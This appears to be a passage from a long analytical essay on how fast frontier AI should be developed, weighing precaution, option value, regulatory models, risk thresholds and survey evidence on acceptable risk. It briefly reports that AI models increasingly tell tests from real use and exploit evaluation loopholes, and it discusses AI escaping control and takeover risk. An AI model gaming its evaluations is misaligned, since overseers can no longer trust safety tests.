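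The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle, which rules out any option that might cause serious harm, forbids waiting as well as acting. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but without it people might die of diseases it could have cured, or in a pandemic it could have stopped.

Ella avoids this paralysis because she compares the worst cases instead of ruling out both options. But her rule no longer always leads her to stop. Going ahead is worth −0.60 to her at the worst credible estimate. Suppose credible estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from stopping go up to 4 percent. Stopping is then worth −19 × 0.04 = −0.76 at worst, so she would go ahead. She would do so whenever the highest credible estimate of the risk from stopping exceeded about 3.2 percent. This threshold is well below 8 percent because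 stopping also gives up the benefits of AI. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a principle that considers only the dangers of new technology, and it means that people who plan for the worst must also consider the worst case for delay.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version of the precautionary principle, using John Rawls's conditions for relying on maximin. It applies when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would risk unacceptable outcomes by choosing another option. Gardiner also limits the principle to "realistic outcomes", as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes in a discussion of how plausible a disaster must be to justify precautions.

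Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions depends largely on the benefits people expect. Extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome, and the wide range of estimates suggests that we lack reliable probabilities. But the conditions also require that people care little about what AI could add to their lives. Jones's planner comes close to meeting this requirement if γ is 2 or more and AI brings only wealth, but the patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison doesn't, because the patient stands to gain centuries of life. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which waiting doesn't do if wars and pandemics could end civilisation in the meantime.

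Gardiner's limit to realistic outcomes raises another difficulty, because dismissing a scenario as unrealistic requires at least a rough idea of its probability, and his rule is for cases where people lack reliable probabilities. He can answer that people can often tell that a danger is more than a fantasy without knowing whether its probability is 0.1 or 8 percent. That seems right, but it does not help when people disagree about whether the danger is realistic at all, as LeCun and Scher do. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture precaution, pointing instead to the varied practices that people use in navigation.

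### Permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite presumption, which he calls permissionless innovation. He argues that people should be free to develop and sell new technologies by default, and that governments should intervene only on clear evidence of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which supports this view, describes it as "a jurisprudential allocation of burdens" and denies that it means an absence of regulation. Thierer's main argument is that the losses from blocking useful products go unseen. People harmed by a product can complain, but nobody may ever find out what a blocked product would have done.

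That is a good reason to distrust a regulator who counts only visible harms. It best supports a presumption of safety where harms are limited and people can correct their mistakes. If a faulty product injures someone, a court can compensate them and a government can ban the product. Neither is possible after an existential catastrophe, so it may be too late to act once there is clear evidence of harm.

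The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as a direct alternative to the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but it also requires weighing the losses a restriction would cause against the risks it would prevent, in proportion to their probability and size. These two parts can conflict. If estimates of the risk run from 3 to 8 percent and the cutoff is 5 percent, the midpoint of 5.5 percent favours restrictions, but their supporters can't prove that the risk exceeds the cutoff. Someone who emphasises proportion would then stop, as Dan does, while someone who emphasises the burden of proof would go ahead.

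### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem with less extreme risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

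The quality of the evidence varies with the risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity. For risks from more capable future systems, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Regulators who required equally strong evidence for every risk would therefore focus on harms that have already happened rather than those that could be largest.

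Safety tests have also become harder to trust, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This slows development if developers bear the burden of proving that a model is safe, but lets it continue if critics must prove that it is dangerous, since danger becomes harder to prove.

Developers have already accepted part of the burden of proof. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. That choice fell between a strict presumption of danger, which would have blocked the release, and a strict presumption of safety, which would not have required the extra safeguards.

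The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described two ways to reduce the dilemma. Under some frameworks, new evidence of risk triggers specific protective measures, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted that edition's account of the dilemma as a starting point for state policy.

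A government can also try to produce the evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of proof leads regulators to neglect some risks, and point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to identify and study the risks, and list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. Dan and Ella could agree on such a programme while still disagreeing about whether to stop, provided it did not delay development much. If the evidence takes years to arrive, they also have to decide whether it is worth waiting for.

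### The value of waiting to learn

When a decision is irreversible, waiting can be valuable because it lets people act on what they learn. Economists call this option value. It does not depend on risk aversion or ambiguity aversion.

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a planned AI system has a hidden flaw that would cause an existential catastrophe. As before, the gain from success is 1 and the loss from catastrophe is 19. Launching now is worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.20. Alternatively, developers can study the system for a year, which uses up 2 percent of the gain. If the flaw exists, the study has an even chance of finding it, in which case they abandon the system. Waiting is then worth

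0.96 × 0.98 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.56

The study does nothing to make the system safer, yet it nearly triples the value of the decision by giving developers a chance to abandon a dangerous system. In general, let q be the probability that the study finds the flaw if there is one, and c the cost of the delay if the system is sound. For someone who would otherwise launch now, waiting is better if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × c

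In this example, q only has to exceed 2.5 percent. The multiplier is L, whereas the earlier rule for safety work used G + L, because finding a flaw that nobody can fix prevents the loss but doesn't secure the gain.

If the flaw could be discovered only in use, q would be zero, and waiting to learn would have a downside and no benefit. People who agree on p, L and c can therefore disagree about a pause because they have different beliefs about q.

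Option value matters to governments as well as developers. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* addresses the problem that technology often changes faster than the law. It argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep regulators' options open. These efforts can begin before anyone knows whether restrictions will be necessary.

### When time brings the evidence

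Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a case in which a planner can learn by waiting. The planner is risk-neutral and decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the sectors using the technology suffer damage, and some of them cannot switch back.

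The main example starts with a 20 percent probability that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and each sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

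The planner starts with the sectors where damage would be smallest and adds others as confidence grows. In the table, which follows from the paper's formulas, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Share of sectors using AI, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors using AI, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
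| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The faster-growing technology spreads more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing AI would do more harm in any sector that could not give it up. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. When the damage from a disaster is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

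In the model, a planner with no aversion to risk can still want to go very slowly. The model is a weaker guide to how slowly people should develop frontier AI, because the years in the table depend on invented disaster risks and a discount rate of 4 percent, and the disaster is an economic loss, not extinction. Most importantly, the model assumes that the planner learns as much from watching an unused technology as from watching one in general use. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about the dangers, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

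### When only use brings the evidence

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that simplification. His model has two periods. If everyone uses AI, it brings a benefit b in each period, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, larger than b. The probability of discovering in the first period that a harmful AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nothing is learned if no one does.

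Suppose first that people can withdraw AI when they discover harm. A planner should then adopt it fully whenever

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result of using AI for one period. The rest is the benefit of continuing if it proves safe. A planner may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it reveals.

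If people can't withdraw AI, widespread early use still reveals harm but also locks it in. The best policy may then be to adopt AI in only part of the economy. The next table applies Gans's payoffs to the earlier stakes, with b = 1, d = 20 and δ = 0.9. Harmful AI then causes a net loss of 19 in each period of full use. (Some of the formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft don't follow from its payoffs, so these figures come from the payoffs directly.)

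| Probability that AI is harmful | First-period use if there is nothing to learn | If use reveals harm and people can withdraw | If use reveals harm and people cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If people can't learn anything from using AI, the cutoff is 5 percent. If they can, it rises to 9.1 percent when they can also withdraw AI, but only to about 5.9 percent when they can't. Irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while the prospect of learning makes a mildly pessimistic one willing to try AI on a limited scale.

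Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. It works best when a product behaves in the laboratory as it will in the world, as many medicines and building materials do. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but it is much harder to test there what happens to education when every student has one.

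Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument does not extend easily to existential catastrophe, where the first clear sign of harm might be the catastrophe itself. His model also assumes that using AI in half the economy halves the damage, but a system that escaped human control might do as much harm from one data centre as from a thousand.

Small experiments are a middle course between general use and a pause. Gans's later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends them for finding harms early enough to limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that a regulator first determine whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model, a tax on expected harm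 doesn't achieve the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back. Both scaling up and the passage of time produce evidence. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to scale up from society's point of view, because it receives more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

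The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows, and makes that the firm's maximum for the period. It updates the maximum as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

They prove that no other policy guarantees the regulator a better result when it doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what the firm wants. If the firm has no private information, the regulator can't improve on its own preferred path. If the firm stops short of the limit, it must have a reason, and any reason strong enough to stop an overeager firm would also stop society. For example, if society would stop at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe but the firm bears only half the loss, the firm would stop at about 9.5 percent, well above what society would accept.

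Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. The results still hold if people can use the time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the further problem of how to pace AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

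The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not ambiguity about the danger, because the regulator must start with a probability that the technology is harmful in order to set the limit. As regulator, Dan would start with 4.05 percent and Ella with 8 percent, so Ella would set a stricter limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

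They also discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Writing in June 2026, they say the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. How reassuring the lack of harm is depends on how likely a dangerous technology was to give some warning by then. Suppose someone started with an 8 percent estimate that the technology was dangerous. If a dangerous technology had an even chance of producing a visible warning in that time, seeing none should lower the estimate to 4.2 percent, which is below Ella's cutoff. If that chance was only 10 percent, the estimate should fall to 7.3 percent, and Ella would still stop.

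## How much risk people say is acceptable

Anyone who sets a limit on how fast AI is developed, or a standard of proof for it, has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Individuals, survey respondents and safety regulators have all named figures, ranging from a few percent to less than one in a million. But they had different catastrophes, time periods and benefits in mind, so the figures are a poor guide to their risk tolerance without knowing what each one refers to.

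### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Public figures often give their p(doom) but rarely say how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he thought it might be as high as 2 percent.

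Under the go-ahead rule, someone with a 2 percent cutoff considers the catastrophe 49 times as bad as getting the answers would be good. Knowledge is the only benefit counted here. If AI also cured diseases, someone with Aaronson's values would gain more and should accept more risk.

Aaronson's 2 percent cutoff is separate from his estimate of the danger, though some readers confused the two. His estimate was also about 2 percent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. But he thought the race was about as likely, or even more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. If AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, going ahead would not raise the total risk, and even someone with a cutoff of zero could agree to it. Aaronson's conclusion, to proceed with extreme caution, therefore depends more on his beliefs than on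 his risk tolerance.

Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, considered a 5 percent risk more than enough reason for one. Aaronson named a lower figure but favoured carrying on, so ranking the two by their figures would get their risk tolerance backwards.

### What Australians said

The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence put such trade-offs to 933 Australians. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

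- 94 percent expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, summarises the answers but does not quote the questions, explain how his team chose the sample or define "catastrophic". An earlier round in 2024 used a nationally representative sample of 1,141 people, according to The Conversation's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*.

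How much risk people say is acceptable depends greatly on how they define catastrophe. MIT researchers' 2026 study of 272 experts defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause such harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A respondent using that definition could accept a risk that they would refuse if they were thinking of human extinction.

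The three answers do not imply a single cutoff either. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year. For AI to kill no more than that on average, its chance of causing human extinction by 2100 would have to stay below about 1 in 730,000. Yet half the sample did not refuse the 1 percent gamble. If all of them would take it, at least 44 percent of the sample both want aviation-level safety and would accept a risk thousands of times higher. These people are not necessarily confused, since some may have pictured everyday products, such as a medical chatbot, when they answered about aviation, and the gamble also offered them something in return.

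### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, based on expert forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier based on AI experts' estimates. He puts the risk of flying at 1 in 30 million per flight and the risk from AI at 2 to 12 percent by 2100. The first figure covers a few hours and the second several decades, so it would be a mistake to divide 2 percent by the risk of one flight, which would give a ratio of 600,000.

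The figure of 4,000 appears to come from yearly deaths instead. Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners (large passenger jets) crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, that makes 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times 150.

The higher ratio also fits this reading. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, the figure IDM quotes from an earlier forecasting tournament, and a further 9 percent chance that it kills a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths then average about 4.3 million a year, 28,000 times the number from flying.

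The periods therefore match, but the comparison has other weaknesses. The 150 deaths a year come from accident records, while the 600,000 are an average over possible futures. AI causes no such disaster in most of those futures, so Noetel goes too far when he says that Australians "currently face" this level of risk. AI would also endanger far more people than flying does. Spread over everyone alive, 600,000 deaths a year means an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000 per person, the same as taking six flights a day.

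The claim that AI falls short of aviation standards holds despite these objections. Even if the forecasters' estimates were a hundred times too high, AI would still kill 40 times as many people on average as flying does.

### What accepting a ten-year delay could reveal

The break-even rule for a one-year delay can be extended to ten years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a ten-year delay that cuts its probability by 4.5 percentage points avoids about 370 million deaths on average. Over the same ten years, about 620 million people will die of other causes. The delay therefore saves lives on balance unless AI would have prevented more than about 60 percent of those deaths. If AI would have halved mortality, as in one of Jones's examples, it would have prevented 310 million deaths, fewer than the 370 million the delay avoids, so the delay would be worthwhile.

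A less deadly catastrophe makes the delay much harder to justify.

| People killed in the catastrophe | Expected deaths the delay avoids | Share of other deaths AI must prevent for the delay to cost lives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 370 million | 60% |
| A tenth of humanity | 37 million | 6% |
| One million people | 45,000 | 0.007% |

People could accept the delay for reasons unrelated to risk tolerance. Some may expect little from AI. In an October 2025 poll of 1,413 Australians by the research company Roy Morgan, 61 percent said that AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally. Someone who thinks so would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years, and would agree to it even if they were willing to take large risks. Others may count future generations, whose loss would outweigh the deaths during the delay.

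Risk aversion can matter too, but only for people who think about humanity as a whole. Suppose AI would end most deaths. A person has a 95 percent chance of being alive afterwards if developers launch now and a 92 percent chance if they wait, mainly because 7.6 percent of people die in the meantime. Someone who cares only about their own survival would therefore prefer launching now, however risk-averse they are. Someone who cares about the number of survivors and uses Buchak's squared function would prefer waiting, because it lowers the chance that everyone dies at once from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. They would score launching now at 0.95² = 0.903 and waiting at 0.995² × 0.924 = 0.915.

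Support for a 50-year delay is harder to explain as concern for people now alive. At today's rate, about 3.1 billion people would die in that time. Assuming the longer delay reduced risk by the same amount, it would save lives overall only if AI would have prevented fewer than 12 percent of those deaths.

Risk aversion explains little of why people refused a 1 percent risk, as with the chance to live to 1,000. If only years of life counted, gaining 20 more years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent for someone with 40 left. The squared function lowers this only to 18 percent. Some respondents may have objected to gambling with other people's lives.

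### How far to trust answers about small risks

A survey can separate risk tolerance from beliefs about risk by stating the probabilities, but only if respondents accept them. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that in the 2024 round, about a third of Australians thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. Someone who believes this may dismiss a stated risk of 5 percent and answer based on their own estimate. Their answer then reflects both how dangerous they think AI is and how much danger they will accept.

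People may also respond more to the benefit promised in a question than to the numbers. In 2024, two thirds of Australians supported a six-month pause to let regulators catch up. In 2025, 80 percent supported a ten-year delay. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but the 2025 question also included a promised tenfold reduction in risk, while the 2024 question included no benefit as definite. If that promise explains the higher support, respondents gave little weight to the length of the delay.

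Estimates of the danger vary just as widely with who answers and how. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent among audience members surveyed before an event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they picked from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent, whereas the researchers wrote in their own numbers. The wording of the question also differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the answer format caused.

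Answers about very small risks are also hard to interpret, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A researcher could test this by asking separate groups about risks of 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. If nearly as many people refused the smallest risk as the largest, they would be objecting to taking the gamble at all, and 1 percent would have no special meaning as a cutoff.

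The Australian results are therefore evidence that people want AI to be much safer than forecasters expect it to be, but they are weaker evidence of any exact limit. The answers are not precise enough for a regulator to turn "half refuse 1 percent" into a legal standard.

### Limits in other industries

Safety regulators have long set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

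When a risk falls between the two nuclear limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics say the rule is vague, makes firms too cautious and holds back innovation.

The table converts the risks in the Australian survey into the same yearly terms, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years.

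| Risk | Yearly chance of death for each person |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 5% by 2100 | 1 in 1,500 |
| AI catastrophe, 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,500 |
| UK nuclear limit, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI catastrophe, 0.5% by 2100 | 1 in 15,000 |
| UK nuclear limit, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 |

On these assumptions, the 10-year delay would lower AI's risk from well above the upper nuclear limit to just below it. Developers would still have to reduce the risk wherever they reasonably could.

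The nuclear limits are too lenient for AI in one way, because they are meant to protect a member of the public near a particular plant. If everyone on Earth faced a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, an average of 820,000 people would die each year. Regulators also commonly set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, which lets them require larger accidents to be rarer. Someone who counts the loss of future generations would demand a far stricter limit for extinction than for any industrial accident.

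Limits borrowed from other industries may also be too strict for AI, because each reflects a judgement about its own industry's benefits, and AI's may be greater. If a nuclear plant doesn't open, people can get electricity from somewhere else. If AI would cure diseases that nothing else can, people have more reason to accept some danger for it.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

A company or regulator sets a risk threshold in advance to define how likely a harm of a given size can be before developers must add safeguards or stop. AI companies have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which identify models that need closer scrutiny by how much computation went into training them.

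Koessler and her co-authors see several advantages in risk thresholds. A capability can be harmless in practice, for instance because criminals have no access to the model, so a limit on risk is closer to what the public cares about than a limit on capabilities. Risk thresholds also let a company treat different dangers consistently. Without a common measure, it might unknowingly accept ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a valuable model ready, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

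The main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so the outcome depends on whose estimate the regulator uses. The credible estimates given earlier range from 0.1 to 8 percent. Spread over 75 years, the lowest gives each person a yearly risk of 1 in 75,000, which the UK nuclear rules would tolerate if the developer had done everything reasonable to reduce it. The highest gives about 1 in 940, which the rules would forbid.

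A threshold stops companies from adjusting the limit to suit a model, but it also gives them a reason to lower their risk estimates to meet it. Outside assessors can reduce this problem if they do not depend on the companies for income or access.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on capabilities. For example, a company would decide how much risk of a biological attack is acceptable, trace the steps by which a model could contribute to one, and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. This is sensible while risk estimates are poor, but it still relies on them. If the company misjudges how likely an ability is to lead to an attack, it will put the capability threshold in the wrong place.

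Experts disagree about what should justify a particular limit on risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. They reached no consensus on whether to base a limit on public preferences, expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis or the practice of other industries. Schuett and colleagues did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

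### A monthly cap on existential risk

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests, as an example, that each frontier company should incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. Several independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient method could develop faster, because its estimated risk would fall.

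The 1 percent figure comes from an estimate of what the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China, not from asking people what risk they would accept. In the example, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. Regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies.

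The proposal calls the limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with the American aviation standard. Half the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a single 1 percent risk, while this cap would allow about 3 percent every month across the industry. But the survey respondents were choosing between a risk and going without AI's benefits. If the alternative to the cap is development at full speed, the choice is between a 40 percent risk and a 75 percent risk, so even someone with a cutoff of 1 percent should support the cap.

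A monthly cap on risk does not by itself limit the total risk. If three companies each run a risk of 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe reaches 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30. If the cap slows development and companies use their full allowance throughout, the extra months of risk can cancel much of the cap's benefit. To hold the total to 40 percent over 30 months, a regulator would need to cap each company's risk at about 0.6 percent a month.

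The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press the assessors for lower estimates, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on the computing power used for development would be less precise but easier to check.

### Keeping both a cap and a deadline

The example cap also assumes that companies can become safe enough before a rival overtakes them. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tests that assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each stage of development by at most 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

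Gan limits the risk to about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as this limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.

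This leaves a little room for error. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is at least 69 percent as productive, the laboratory can keep both by spending a year entirely on safety and then following its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not show whether the laboratory can keep both promises.

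At the 69 percent level, this policy reduces the total risk from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years. An 8 percent risk is still higher than any limit that Aaronson, Elmore or the Australian respondents considered.

Gan bases his starting figure for how productive safety research is on the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk to 40 percent, not on a measurement. His result also depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent instead of 75 would need to halve it only about once to meet the same ceiling, and that would take roughly three months.

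Gan's formula also gives the minimum time needed to meet a stricter standard. If losing control of AI meant that everyone died, the UK's upper nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would be about 5,900 times stricter than his ceiling. Meeting it would take at least 54 months, three years longer than development at full speed. Meeting the lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would take at least four and a half years longer than full speed. These are minimums because they leave no computing power for building the models and assume that each month of research keeps removing the same share of the danger. If research were half as productive, the delays would be at least seven and a half years and nearly eleven.

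All but the last of these periods are shorter than the ten years that 80 percent of the Australians said they would wait. The 12-month deadline in Gan's model comes from the rival, not from public impatience.

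## Whether risk attitudes explain who wants AI slowed

The Australians who would wait ten years for safer AI may dislike risk, think AI is very dangerous, or expect little benefit from it. A survey can distinguish these reasons only if it measures people's attitudes to risk separately from their beliefs about AI.

### The gender gap and the lottery question

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues took this approach in *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* to study why women are more sceptical of AI than men. They surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, using an opt-in panel run by the polling company YouGov. The study appeared in PNAS Nexus in January 2026, according to Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk*.

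Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. The women's average was 11 percent higher, which some news reports misread as women being 11 percent more likely to think the risks greater. Both averages were below the midpoint, so on average neither sex agreed with the statement.

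In a study described in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* (Ulea, 2026), researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The options pay the same on average, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should take the sure sum. More women than men took it. The gender gap in scepticism about AI appeared only among people who took the sure sum, while women who chose the gamble were about as sceptical as men who did.

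This pattern is weaker evidence that risk aversion causes the gap than it may seem. If women were more sceptical only because more of them are risk-averse, risk-averse women and risk-averse men should have rated AI alike, and they did not. The difference in how many women and men are risk-averse is also unlikely to produce a gap of 0.49 points by itself. If 70 percent of women and 60 percent of men took the sure sum, for example, risk-averse people would have to rate AI 4.9 points higher than gamblers, nearly half the scale, to explain the whole gap.

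One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the lottery question doesn't measure how strongly people dislike risk. Someone who values the coin toss at $930 and someone who values it at $330 both take the sure $1,000, so the risk-averse women may have disliked gambles more than the risk-averse men did. Women may also have had more to lose, since they hold more of the clerical and administrative jobs that AI threatens, and among people without a degree they were more exposed to automation than men.

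In open-ended answers, women were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits were, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). They were 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were unsure or that there were none. Someone who expects less from AI has a reason to be sceptical of it regardless of their attitude to risk.

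### Varying the odds of job gains

The researchers also ran an experiment that told respondents the odds, so that their own forecasts would matter less. Each respondent read about an employer considering adopting generative AI. The stated chance of a net gain in jobs ranged from 30 to 100 percent. When the gain was certain, women supported adoption about as much as men. At 30 percent, women's support averaged 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's averaged 2.98.

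Borwein and colleagues report that women's support for government intervention rose as the job gains became less certain. Men's support barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. This is the study's most relevant result on slowing AI, but it concerns intervention over jobs at one company. Someone could want to protect workers from AI without wanting laboratories to develop it more slowly.

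Beatrice Magistro, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". But the experiment told people the odds, so it tested their attitudes to risk rather than ambiguity. Lower odds also made the expected result worse, not just less certain, so even someone with no aversion to risk should support adoption less as the odds fall.

In the next table, the value of adoption is the chance of a job gain times the size of the gain, minus the chance of a job loss times the size of the loss. The gain is 1 for everyone, and the loss is 1 unless the column gives another value.

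| Chance of a net job gain | No aversion to gambles | No aversion, but twice as much to lose | Double weight on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

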